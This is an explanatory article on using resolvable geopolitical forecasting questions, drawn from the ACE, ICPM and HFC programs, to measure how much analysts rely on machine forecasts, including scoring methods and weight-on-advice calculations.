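# Using resolvable geopolitical forecasting questions to study how far people rely on machine forecasts

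## Why researchers use forecasting questions to study reliance

Intelligence analysts judge what foreign governments, armed groups and markets will probably do. Some now consult a machine forecast, which is a probability produced by a statistical model or an AI system, such as a 35% chance that a ceasefire collapses within a month. Researchers want to know whether analysts give that forecast the right weight. To find out, they need to know what happened, and for most strategic judgments nobody ever establishes that. Questions in forecasting tournaments, however, have a deadline and a stated source for the answer. Within weeks or months, a researcher can check the analyst's forecast, the machine's forecast, and whether moving toward the machine's forecast made the analyst more accurate.

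The matter is urgent because agencies are adopting AI quickly. In *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that the CIA cannot wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists. Analysts are debating what work to hand over. In *AI and expertise*, an essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Martin describes intelligence as work that policymakers delegate to a service, which observes the world and makes sense of it for them. An analyst who adopts a machine's probability delegates part of that work again. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under tempo* that platforms built for speed can wear down analytic judgment through pressures that "rarely manifest as immediate error". If that is right, supervisors need a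 deliberate test, because they will learn of the problem late if they wait for visible blunders.

Researchers wanted such a test before today's AI systems existed. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence community, spent nearly three years, up to May 2020, on a program that combined human and machine forecasts. IARPA's official summary, *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, lists ways to train people to weigh human against machine judgments among the program's goals. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which reanalyzes data from the program, describes one aim as finding out whether people would forecast better if they could see model predictions.

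### Two judgments about the same country

Suppose an analyst who covers country A has to answer two questions in the same week.

| | Will country A impose sanctions on country B by 30 June? | Is country A's leadership preparing for a long confrontation? |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as "yes" | A legal measure against B takes effect | No agreed sign |
| Deadline | 30 June | None |
| Source of the answer | Country A's official gazette | Private intentions, which leaders may hide or change |
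| When a researcher can score it | 1 July | Possibly never |

The sanctions question is resolvable because it has a deadline and names the source that will settle it. Its wording still needs care, because a travel ban on a single official might or might not count as sanctions, and a government can announce a measure in June that takes effect in August. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, calls the standard for clear wording the clairvoyance test. A question passes if its outcome leaves no real room for debate, so a true clairvoyant could answer it without first asking what it meant.

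*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reproduces further rules, written for AI agents that draft tournament questions from news articles. The source must still exist on the day of resolution. A good forecast should fall between 5% and 95%, and the agents should avoid questions where a forecaster can do little better than look up an existing forecast or an option price. The last two rules also suit reliance research. If the analyst and the machine both start at 99%, the analyst's final forecast will be the same whether they follow the machine or ignore it, so the researcher cannot tell how far the analyst relies on the machine.

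The confrontation question is an open-ended strategic judgment, an assessment of intentions, causes or long-run direction that no single dated event can prove right or wrong. Almost every word in it is open to interpretation. "Leadership" may mean a president or a cabinet whose members disagree. "Preparing" implies a purpose, but a government that fills its grain reserves may expect a siege or only a bad harvest. "Long" specifies no duration. Adding a date would turn it into a different question. "Will country A extend conscription by 31 December?" can be resolved clearly, but the answer would not show what the government intends, because it might extend conscription to deter a war or to please voters.

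Vague wording also protects forecasters from being proved wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on context. They also describe how forecasters in trouble claim that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. An analyst who expected a long confrontation can make either claim for years. So can anyone defending a machine that gave the same advice, and a researcher then has no grounds for saying that the advice helped or did harm.

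### What counts as relying on a machine

Reliance is how far a person's final forecast depends on the machine forecast they saw. It is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. A questionnaire about how much analysts trust a tool is therefore a poor substitute for a record of how they used its forecasts.

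People over-rely on a machine forecast when moving toward it makes their final forecast less accurate, and under-rely on it when they hold back from a move that would have improved their accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) connects over-reliance and under-reliance to "misuse" and "disuse" in a 1997 typology of automation. Appropriate reliance means following the machine forecast when that improves accuracy and discounting it when it does not.

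For yes-or-no advice, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the informative cases into four. A person who starts out right and receives wrong advice can keep their answer (correct self-reliance) or switch (over-reliance). A person who starts out wrong and receives right advice can switch (correct AI reliance) or keep their answer (incorrect self-reliance). When the person's first answer matches the advice, researchers can't infer reliance. The same is true of probabilities. An analyst who thinks 70%, sees a machine forecast of 70% and submits 70% may have used the forecast or ignored it.

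Reliance is harder to judge when forecasts are probabilities, because a forecast of 20% is neither correct nor incorrect when the event occurs. Even for yes-or-no answers, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to defining appropriate reliance as following the AI whenever it is correct. If a machine is right on nine of every ten questions where it and the analyst disagree, and the analyst can't tell which one it gets wrong, the analyst does best by always following the machine. The usual measure would still count one in ten of those questions as over-reliance.

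Guo and colleagues find a contradiction in published experiments. People working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too little. Yet the experimenters traced most of the loss to people accepting bad recommendations, which is usually defined as following the AI too much. Guo and colleagues would instead judge reliance by expected score, comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. This distinguishes people who follow the AI too often or too rarely from those who follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong questions.

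It is uncertain how much people should rely on machine forecasts in geopolitics. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* calls the field an "algorithm-unfriendly domain" because its data are hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past cases are comparable, but also predicts that accuracy will improve greatly when algorithms assist people. How much weight a machine forecast should get depends on the model and the question, and changes as models improve, so researchers have to keep measuring it.

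Existing studies provide limited evidence about how professionals, such as analysts who have followed one country for a decade, rely on AI. Raees and Papangelis began with 729 search results and found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. The studies did not share a metric. Twenty tested novices, and only two involved people with experience of the subject or of AI.

### Watching someone take advice

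Researchers commonly study reliance with the judge-advisor design, which *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* credits to Sniezek and Buckley. One person, the judge, makes an estimate, receives advice and may then revise the estimate. The advisor is often a stranger the judge never meets. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* lists some of the tasks used, such as guessing the year the Suez Canal opened or a person's weight from a photograph, and notes that researchers have since used AI systems as advisors. The size of the revision is a finer measure of reliance than whether the judge accepted the advice.

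In the sanctions example, the analyst reads the question and the background material and enters 30%. The screen then shows a machine forecast of 60%. The analyst, who can keep the first number, adopt the machine's, or choose one in between, enters 40%. The researcher can see that the analyst moved a third of the way toward the machine's forecast. Without the first entry, the final 40% would be hard to interpret, because an analyst who believed 40% all along and ignored the machine would have entered the same number.

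Asking for a first estimate can make a study less realistic. At work, an analyst may well see the machine's number before forming any view, and someone who has just committed to 30% may resist that number more than someone who hasn't given an estimate. Researchers have mostly accepted this loss of realism. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected judgments in sequence and four presented the advice together with the task, with some studies using both methods.

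The design has produced a large body of results outside geopolitics. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Judges moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the advisor's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. People therefore respond to how an advisor is described, and a wrong description can mislead them. An analyst who hears that a model is experimental may discount its forecasts heavily even if its record is excellent.

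When a researcher asks participants on 1 June whether country A will impose sanctions by the end of the month, nobody knows the answer. In the Suez Canal task, by contrast, the experimenter knows that the canal opened in 1869, and a participant might know it too. With geopolitical questions, the answer cannot leak into the experiment, and participants have to cope with real uncertainty, as analysts do. However, the researcher has to wait for the questions to resolve.

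### Scoring the forecasts

When the deadline passes, the researcher scores the analyst's first forecast, the machine's forecast and the analyst's final one. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, and a lower score is better. The version that runs from 0 to 2 adds the squared errors for both outcomes, "yes" and "no".

A forecast of 20% that sanctions will be imposed implies an 80% chance that they will not. If no sanctions come, the error is 0.2 on each side, and the score is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If sanctions do come, the error is 0.8 on each side, and the score is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. A forecaster who has no idea and enters 50% scores 0.5 either way. Some publications count only the "yes" side, which halves every figure, so scores from different studies can be compared directly only if they use the same version.

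Tetlock explains that the Brier score, which squares errors, gives forecasters a reason to report what they really believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% and reports 20% can expect an average score of 0.32, while rounding down to 0% worsens the expected score to 0.40. Reliance research depends on this honesty, because if an analyst exaggerates a final forecast to look decisive, it is poor evidence of how much the machine changed the analyst's mind.

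One resolved question is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, and a sound forecast of 20% will then score 1.28. A researcher needs many questions to tell whether an analyst who moved toward the machine's forecasts gained by it on average. The average score also combines two skills that Tetlock separates. Calibration means that events the forecaster rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving much higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. A forecaster who only enters 40% and 60% may be perfectly calibrated but of little use. A machine can improve one skill and not the other. For instance, it can move an overconfident analyst toward historical frequencies without helping that analyst tell a dangerous crisis from a routine one.

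### Rigor and relevance

Forecasting tournaments provide many resolvable questions. The intelligence community selected more than 200 for the first two years of Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), IARPA's tournament program. Tetlock and colleagues say the questions ranged from the price of Brent crude oil to clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea. Staff with security clearances traded on questions of the same form in an internal market, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM).

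Tetlock, who helped build the winning ACE team, told the 2015 class that "there is a tradeoff between rigor and relevance." Rigorous questions resolve within a set time and with complete clarity. Policymakers care about the stability of the Eurozone or the intentions of Vladimir Putin, and Tetlock said nobody can enter those questions in a tournament. A tournament can ask about Spanish bond yields, but a skeptic can fairly say that they reveal "not very much" about the future of the Eurozone. Tetlock also repeated critics' comparison with the drunk who searches for his keys under the lamppost because the light is better there.

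*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) makes the same point about threats to human survival, where a rigorous answer may take decades to arrive. It recommends a mixture of questions: "some, rigorously resolvable albeit of shaky relevance; others, indisputably relevant albeit of shaky resolvability". There is some evidence that better question writing can ease this trade-off between relevance and resolvability. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) found that questions drawn from expert interviews could be much more informative about a distant outcome than the most popular questions on public platforms, though only eight forecasters supplied the ratings and the subject was extinction risk from AI.

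A policymaker who needs to understand country A's intentions gains little from a forecast about one sanctions decree, but a researcher studying how analysts use the machine may gain a good deal from it. A minor question can reveal an analyst's habit as well as a major one, provided the analyst has the same habit in both settings. The case for using such questions depends mostly on that condition. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that work on over-reliance has concentrated on fields with clear standards for a right answer, such as medicine and programming, and that over-reliance is harder to detect where no such standard exists. Researchers therefore need evidence on whether an analyst's reliance on a machine forecast about sanctions by 30 June predicts how far the same analyst will rely on a machine when judging whether country A's leaders are preparing for a long confrontation.

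## How the three government programs produced their questions

IARPA ran ACE to find the best way of combining many people's forecasts. The ICPM gave cleared staff a place to pool what they knew. Only HFC dealt with how people use machine forecasts, showing them to some of its participants and recording what those participants entered afterwards. Researchers can borrow questions from all three programs, but what they can learn depends on who answered, what the respondents entered and how much of the record outsiders can see.

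| | ACE | ICPM | HFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2011–2015 | 2010–2020 | 2017–2020 |
| Who forecast | Volunteers from outside government | Government staff and contractors with top-secret clearance | Volunteers at first, later paid online workers |
| What they entered | Mostly probabilities | Trades, in points | Probabilities |
| What advice they saw | No machine forecast | The market price | A machine forecast, for some people on some questions |
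| What outsiders can see | Good Judgment Project forecasts | Summary figures | Questions, outcomes, individual forecasts and model output |

### ACE: one set of questions for every team

IARPA funded ACE from 2010 to 2015, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). The forecasting began in 2011, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting*, a guide from ARLIS, an intelligence research laboratory at the University of Maryland. Several teams of researchers competed, working mainly with prediction polls, in which people type in a probability. Each team looked for a better way to combine thousands of these probabilities into one forecast.

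Because the intelligence community chose the questions, no team could favor topics that suited its method. ACE's questions covered events between two weeks and two years in the future, according to *HFC Proposers' Day* (Goldstein, 2016), a briefing for organizations that might bid on the later program, HFC. Goldstein planned 350 to 500 questions a year for HFC and called that more than three times ACE's number, which puts ACE at no more than about 165 a year. Since ACE produced over 200 in its first two years, the whole program probably produced between 400 and 650.

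The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. Samotin and colleagues attribute its success to training people to avoid common biases, grouping them into teams, and giving more weight to superforecasters, the small group with the best accuracy records. IARPA later adopted a version of the winning method as its standard for what a crowd can do without machine help. According to the rules of IARPA's 2018 public contest, the *Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge*, the method keeps the most recent forecasts and gives more weight to people who have been accurate, update often and have finished a short training course. It then averages the weighted forecasts and pushes the result toward 0% or 100%, because a crowd's average tends to be too cautious. For example, an average of 70% might become 80%.

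Goldstein did not count this as a hybrid method because the computer only combined people's forecasts. ACE therefore produced settled questions and a large record of unaided human forecasts, which the Good Judgment Project has made public, but no evidence of how far people rely on machine forecasts. Researchers who want that evidence from ACE questions have to produce machine forecasts for them and recruit new participants who, like people in the Suez Canal task, may already know the answers.

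### The ICPM: probabilities from trading

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried to open a market in geopolitical events in 2003. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) says it closed the same year amid controversy over betting on national security. When IARPA and an office of the Director of National Intelligence launched the ICPM on the classified network in 2010, traders used points instead of money.

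Samotin and colleagues explain the mechanism with an option that pays $1.00 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. If the option trades at $0.60, the market's forecast is roughly 60%. A trader who believes the chance is 80% expects to gain $0.20 by buying at that price, which pushes the price up. A trader who believes the chance is 40% sells, which pushes the price down. The price settles when neither side wants to trade further.

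That makes a trade a poor record of what one person thinks. Traders who put the chance at 65% and at 95% will both buy at $0.60, and the size of each purchase may reflect how many points the trader has left as much as how sure they are. People also make some trades for reasons unrelated to the event. Ciocca and colleagues warn that a market can reward good timing more than accuracy, and one official they interviewed recalled "a fair amount of gaming" on a classified platform. A poll is better for studying reliance because it records each person's own probability.

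The participants, however, were the people such studies most need. The market drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, an average of 44 each, but only several hundred traded regularly. Taking part was voluntary, so the heaviest traders were presumably those who already liked numerical forecasts, and their habits may differ from those of colleagues who never logged in.

The ICPM's forecasts compared well with those in intelligence reports, but no office took it on permanently. According to Samotin and colleagues, the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole intelligence community, took charge of the market and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was not a research agency's job, and funding ran out in 2020. Ciocca and colleagues list no closing year in their 2022 table of forecasting programs, but Samotin and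 colleagues state that the market no longer operates.

### What came after the market

A public platform, INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk), appeared two years later. In January 2022 it announced that it would replace Foretell, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had run since early 2020 (INFER, 2022). ARLIS and the software company Cultivate Labs operated INFER with a grant from Open Philanthropy. Ciocca and colleagues describe it as the first of three planned platforms. The other two were for civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence community. RAND, a policy research organization, has since taken over INFER as part of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and RAND's *About INFER* names Cultivate Labs as the supporting partner.

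INFER differs from the ICPM in its participants and topics. Anyone can take part, so its forecasters are not a sample of analysts. Its first questions were about artificial intelligence, quantum computing, biotechnology and the effects of climate change, and geopolitics was to be added later.

The British government launched Cosmic Bazaar, a platform closer to the ICPM, in 2020 as a prediction poll for civil servants, diplomats and intelligence analysts. By April 2021, 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, and by November they had made 19,000. The platform ranks people by accuracy and offers no other reward. Ciocca and colleagues described it as operating in June 2022 and presented it as a model for the United States. The participation counts show that officials will use such a platform, but they don't measure how accurate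 the forecasts are.

### HFC: machines that had to work alone

IARPA (2017) announced HFC on 18 August 2017. Three contractors built competing systems: the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, the defense company Raytheon BBN, and the private research company HRL Laboratories. IARPA's closing summary lists only the first two as prime performers and names MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, as the testing partner. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA hybrid forecasting* puts Raytheon's contract at $14.5 million. Goldstein managed the program and, according to an IARPA (2019) biography, also helped manage the ICPM.

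As in ACE, the contractors had no say over the questions. In his briefing, Goldstein ruled out proposals for better ways of writing them. The sponsor and its testers decided what to ask, which dataset would supply the answer, and when and how to score it. This kept the contest fair, but it also kept the program from researching whether different questions would have been more useful to analysts.

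Volunteers made the early forecasts. So many applied through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, that IARPA reopened registration for a second group. By 2019 the participants were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who earned $20 a week if they made at least five forecasts and could win prizes for accuracy. They chose which questions to answer, with some guidance from the software. Their forecasts are therefore disproportionately about subjects they felt they knew, where people may rely on machine forecasts less than on other subjects.

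The question set that researchers know best comes from the program's second randomized trial, which ran from April to November 2019. Benjamin (2023), in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, reports that the trial had 398 questions and 1,085 users. New questions came out on the same day each week and stayed open for two weeks to the full eight months, with an average of 87 days.

Of the 398 questions, 205 were binary (two possible answers) and 193 had three to five possible answers. Of those 193, 154 had answers with a natural order, such as price bands for a barrel of oil, and 39 had unordered answers, such as the candidates in a presidential election. On ordered questions, the testers gave partial credit for a near miss. For example, if the lowest of three price bands is correct, a forecaster who puts all the probability on the middle band scores 1, and one who puts it all on the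 highest band scores 2, where lower scores are better.

About 45% of the questions were about a number in a single time series, such as a country's interest rate as published by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. For these, the University of Southern California's system, SAGE, could produce a machine forecast from start to finish. It read the question, found the matching series, fitted a statistical model to past values and projected the series to the deadline. The main model that participants saw, ARIMA, uses only a series' own history. If it projects an exchange rate of 1.10 with a standard error of 0.02, the machine forecast for a question with three bands is about 16% for a rate below 1.08, 68% for a rate between 1.08 and 1.12, and 16% for a higher rate.

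The rules required all of this to happen automatically. Engineers could fix bugs, but they could not choose the data or model for a particular question or adjust the settings by hand. Sometimes the teams learned of a new data source only a couple of hours before participants saw the question that used it. In earlier comparisons of people and models, specialists had usually built each model themselves. IARPA wanted to know what a machine could do across hundreds of questions without that labor, so that people could save their attention for the questions that needed it.

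The rule affects how to interpret participants' behavior. They saw a general-purpose projection, made quickly and without knowledge of the news, rather than the best forecast a skilled modeler could have made for each question. A participant who ignored a flat projection of an interest rate because they knew the central bank would meet the following week was using information the model lacked. It would be a mistake to count every such case as under-reliance.

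Harvard's Dataverse, a public archive, holds SAGE's model output and its users' forecasts, activity and scores. A second collection there contains the questions' details and outcomes, and the forecasts of the comparison group, which saw no machine forecasts. YuehHanChen has posted files on newer questions from Good Judgment Open and INFER as *forecasting_raw* on the data-sharing site Hugging Face.

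### One question, from wording to answer

IARPA's 2018 contest ran in parallel with HFC and used largely the same questions, about 25 a month. One sample question that IARPA used to advertise the contest concerned tariffs on imported solar panels, which the United States announced in January 2018. South Korea, a major exporter, objected. An official in Washington might have wondered whether the tariffs would sour relations with an ally. Nobody could score a forecast about that, so the sample question was whether South Korea would file a dispute over solar panels against the United States at the World Trade Organization (WTO) before March 2018.

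Each part of the wording prevents a disagreement about the outcome. Naming the WTO rules out angry speeches and retaliatory tariffs, and naming solar panels rules out complaints about other products. The WTO publishes the date on which a government opens a dispute, so whoever judges the outcome only has to check a list. The word "file" is still slightly ambiguous. It could mean the request for consultations that starts a WTO case or the request for a panel of judges that may come later, so a careful drafter would specify the request for consultations.

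Under the contest's rules, each forecasting day ended just after 2 p.m. Eastern time. The last forecast before then counted for the next 24 hours and carried over until the forecaster changed it. The organizers scored each forecast for every day the question was open and compared the score with the crowd's. If the event did not happen, a forecaster at 20% beat a crowd at 40% by 0.24 points for that day. Entrants also had to promise not to influence the events in the questions or do anything that might cause civil unrest.

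February ended without a filing, and the answer was no. South Korea opened the dispute on 14 May.

An analyst who was sure that South Korea would fight the tariffs might have entered 90%. A machine forecast based on how seldom governments file such cases within a few weeks might have been 10%. The analyst would have scored 1.62 and the machine 0.02, where lower is better. An analyst who moved halfway, to 50%, would have scored 0.5, and a researcher would conclude that following the machine had helped and that following it further would have helped more. That conclusion is correct for the question as asked, but the analyst was wrong only about how soon South Korea would act, not about what it intended. Forecasters often excuse a miss by saying that the event will happen eventually, and in this case it did. The score rewards relying on the machine for the timing and gives no credit for the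 judgment about intentions, which a policymaker may have cared about more.

### Why the lists filled up with prices and counts

The topics in Goldstein's 2016 plan were changes of national leadership, civil conflict, wars between states, troop movements, terrorist attacks, elections, epidemics and economic growth. By 2019, many of the topics were numerical. Participants forecast exchange rates, oil prices, cases of flu and dengue fever, battle deaths, acts of piracy, computer security breaches and the number of earthquakes. Axios' *A contest to beat geopolitical "superforecasters"* (2019) reported that the second public contest included a question on the closing price of gold.

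The shift happened partly because testers had hundreds of questions to settle in a season and could not debate each one. Published numbers let them settle questions without debate. Much of the rest of the shift happened because a model that works without human help needs a long, regular data series in a known place, which exists for a country's interest rate but not for a leader's resolve. Where no series existed, the drafters could ask about acts that leave a dated record, such as an election, a resignation or a WTO filing.

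A resolvable question can miss part of what an analyst wants to know. An analyst may want to know whether a government is losing control of a province, while tournament organizers can ask how many battle deaths a named dataset will record there in July. The two are related, but the count will fall if the rebels win and the fighting stops, or if journalists can no longer reach the area. Health questions have the same problem. IARPA's sample questions included whether the World Health Organization would confirm more than ten cases of Marburg virus in 2018, and confirmed cases depend on laboratories as well as on the disease.

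The OECD and OPEC, the oil exporters' group, sometimes revise past figures when they publish new ones, so a model may have learned from values that no longer appear in the series. A question therefore has to specify which release will be used to resolve it. SAGE's developers found that bad data caused more of their poor forecasts than bad models did.

More than half of the 2019 questions still had no obvious time series behind them, including those about elections and resignations, which most resemble an analyst's work. SAGE could show participants its ARIMA forecast on only 177 of the 398 questions, and nearly all of those were about prices, rates and counts. Most participants had no machine forecast for questions such as whether a president would resign, so HFC's data on reliance mainly concern how people treat a projected number.

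## How reliance is calculated once a question resolves

A judge-advisor experiment gives the researcher three probabilities for each question and, after the deadline, an outcome. The probabilities are enough to calculate the weight on advice, which is the share of the distance from a person's first forecast to the machine's that the person moves:

weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (machine forecast − first forecast)

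Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a ceasefire collapses this month at 30%, sees a machine forecast of 70% and then revises the estimate to 40%. The analyst has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the machine forecast, so the weight on that forecast is 0.25. An analyst who ignored the machine would have a weight of 0, and one who adopted its number would have a weight of 1.

The outcome matters only when the researcher wants to know whether 0.25 was a good weight. These are the Brier scores:

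| | Forecast | Score if the ceasefire collapses | Score if it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Machine | 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Final | 40% | 0.72 | 0.32 |

If the ceasefire collapses, moving from 30% to 40% improves the analyst's score by 0.26, and adopting the machine's forecast would have improved it by 0.80. If the ceasefire holds, the move worsens the score by 0.14, and the analyst should have stayed at 30%. Among weights from 0 to 1, the best weight on the machine's forecast in hindsight is therefore always 0 or 1.

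Yet 0.25 may have been exactly right. If ceasefires like this one collapse 40% of the time, a forecast of 40% has the best possible expected score, 0.48, compared with 0.50 for the first forecast and 0.66 for the machine's. A researcher who judged each case by its outcome would find under-reliance in 40 of every 100 such cases and over-reliance in the other 60, although the analyst made no mistake in any of them. Guo and colleagues make the same objection for yes-or-no advice, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) raises it against measures that count "incorrect switches" after the outcome is known.

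### The weight that minimizes error

With many resolved questions, a researcher can work out which weight would have served the analyst best on average. Let e_h be the human error, meaning the first forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Let e_m be the machine's error. If the ceasefire collapses, e_h is −0.7 and e_m is −0.3. An analyst who puts weight w on the machine ends up with an error of e_h − w(e_h − e_m). Squaring that and averaging over all the questions, with E standing for the average, gives:

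E[e_h²] − 2w(E[e_h²] − E[e_h·e_m]) + w²E[(e_h − e_m)²]

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point is where the slope is zero:

best weight = (E[e_h²] − E[e_h·e_m]) / E[(e_h − e_m)²]

The numerator grows when the human makes large errors that the machine does not share. The denominator is the average squared difference between the human and machine forecasts, because the outcome cancels when one error is subtracted from the other.

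The idea is old in economics. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, credits Bates and Granger with deriving the weights for pairs of forecasts in 1969. The review adds that a regression with no constant term, and with weights constrained to sum to one, gives the same weights. A researcher can therefore regress "outcome minus first forecast" on "machine forecast minus first forecast" with no constant term, and the slope is the weight on the machine forecast.

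Suppose the analyst's average squared error is 0.20 (a Brier score of 0.40), the machine's is 0.15 (a score of 0.30), and the average product of their errors is 0.12. The best weight on the machine's forecast is 0.08/0.11, or about 0.73, which would lower the analyst's score to 0.284. An analyst who always used a weight of 0.25 would score 0.334, which is better than working alone but worse than copying the machine.

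When the human and the machine are equally accurate, E[e_h²] equals E[e_m²]. The denominator is then twice the numerator, so the best weight is 0.5 however closely their errors are related, as long as their forecasts differ. This is the reasoning behind a common benchmark. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) note in *Algorithm appreciation* that someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should generally average the two opinions. The benchmark applies to a machine only if it is about as accurate as the person it advises. For example, an analyst who gives a weight of 0.3 to a much less accurate model is relying on it too much.

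How much the weight matters depends on how closely the analyst's errors match the machine's. If the two are equally accurate and nearly always wrong together, perhaps because both extrapolate the same trend, averaging their forecasts might improve a score of 0.40 only to 0.39. Even a weight far from the best one would then barely worsen the score. A researcher should therefore report how much the score worsened as well as how far the weight was from the best one.

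The best weight is also an estimate, and often an imprecise one. With the figures above and 100 independent questions, its 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 0.22 around 0.73, so the researcher could barely rule out simple averaging. The margin widens quickly when the analyst and the machine tend to agree. If their forecasts were typically 10 points apart instead of 33, the margin after 100 questions would be nearly 0.9. *Forecast combinations* describes the same problem across five decades of research, in which economists have struggled to estimate how errors are related and equal weights have been hard to beat. In the example, averaging scores 0.295, almost as good as the best weight's 0.284.

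The Bates and Granger weights assume, among other things, that forecasts are right on average (*Corrected Forecast Combinations*, 2026). An analyst who sets every probability 15 points too high may seem like someone who should rely more on the machine, when subtracting 15 points would work better. A researcher can check for this bias by including a constant in the regression.

### Telling good advice from bad

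A single best weight treats all questions alike. Suppose half the questions are about prices, where the machine scores 0.20 and people score 0.60, and half are about whether leaders will resign, where the figures are the other way round. Suppose also that the average product of the errors is 0.10 on both kinds. Across all the questions, people and machine are equally accurate, so the best constant weight is 0.5. Three analysts can have that average weight and get very different results:

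| | Weight on price questions | Weight on leadership questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who always meets the machine halfway | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Analyst who follows it only on prices | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Analyst who follows it only on leaders | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

The second analyst can tell good advice from bad, but the average weight doesn't show this. An average can also hide differences between people. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites Soll and Larrick's warning that a mean weight suggests everyone compromises, when people may be using a mixture of strategies. A mean of 0.3 could come from ten people who each moved 30% of the way to the advice, or from three who copied it and seven who ignored it. Researchers should plot the individual weights before interpreting the mean.

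Guo and colleagues separate the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely (reliance loss) from the loss from following it on the wrong questions (discrimination loss). They look only at cases where the AI's recommendation differs from the person's own, and they compare the person with two ideal decision-makers. One is unconstrained, while the other must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did but picks the best occasions for it. Reliance loss is the gap between the two ideals, and discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained ideal and the person. They express both as shares of what the unconstrained ideal gains over always using the better of the two sources, the AI or the person's own judgment.

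The distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI of similar accuracy. The experimenters had suspected that explanations led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions, so telling participants to trust the AI less would not have addressed the main problem.

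This method is harder to apply to geopolitics. To calculate the ideal score, the researcher needs to know how often the machine beats the person in each kind of situation, but every question about a ceasefire or an election is in some way unique. If the researcher treats each question as its own kind, the "ideal" decision-maker picks whichever forecast turned out better, so the score again depends on hindsight. Guo and colleagues treat this score as an upper bound and get a lower bound by grouping similar cases. With a few dozen questions, the two bounds may be far apart.

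*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the separation is worth the effort. It tested four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials, and measured appropriate reliance as the share of trials in which people accepted correct advice or overrode incorrect advice. Someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%. The score rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the richest because people given the richer displays became more willing to accept advice of any kind. They were no better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

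The 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured reliance on yes-or-no advice in three ways. Ten compared only the advice with the final answer, ten focused on cases where the first answer and the advice disagreed, and two tracked whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. These methods can lead to different classifications of the same behavior. If a person starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and still ends up right, the case counts as appropriate reliance under the first method, is left out under the second, and is "beneficial under-reliance" under the third.

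### When nobody recorded the first forecast

In HFC, participants who had access to a machine forecast saw it on the same page where they entered their own. They gave no forecast before seeing it, so nobody can calculate their weight on advice directly. In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) therefore estimated what the participants would have thought without the machine.

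They used a model that DeGroot published in 1974 to describe how people in a network average one another's opinions. Applied to a machine, it is:

final forecast = α × prior + (1 − α) × machine forecast

The prior is the person's belief before seeing the machine's forecast, and α is the weight on that belief, equal to 1 minus the weight on advice. Abeliuk and colleagues took the prior from a control group whose members saw the same historical chart without the machine's projection. Suppose that, on one question in one week, the control group averages 30%, the machine's forecast is 70%, and the people who saw it average 40%. Then α is 0.75 and the weight on advice is 0.25, as in the ceasefire example.

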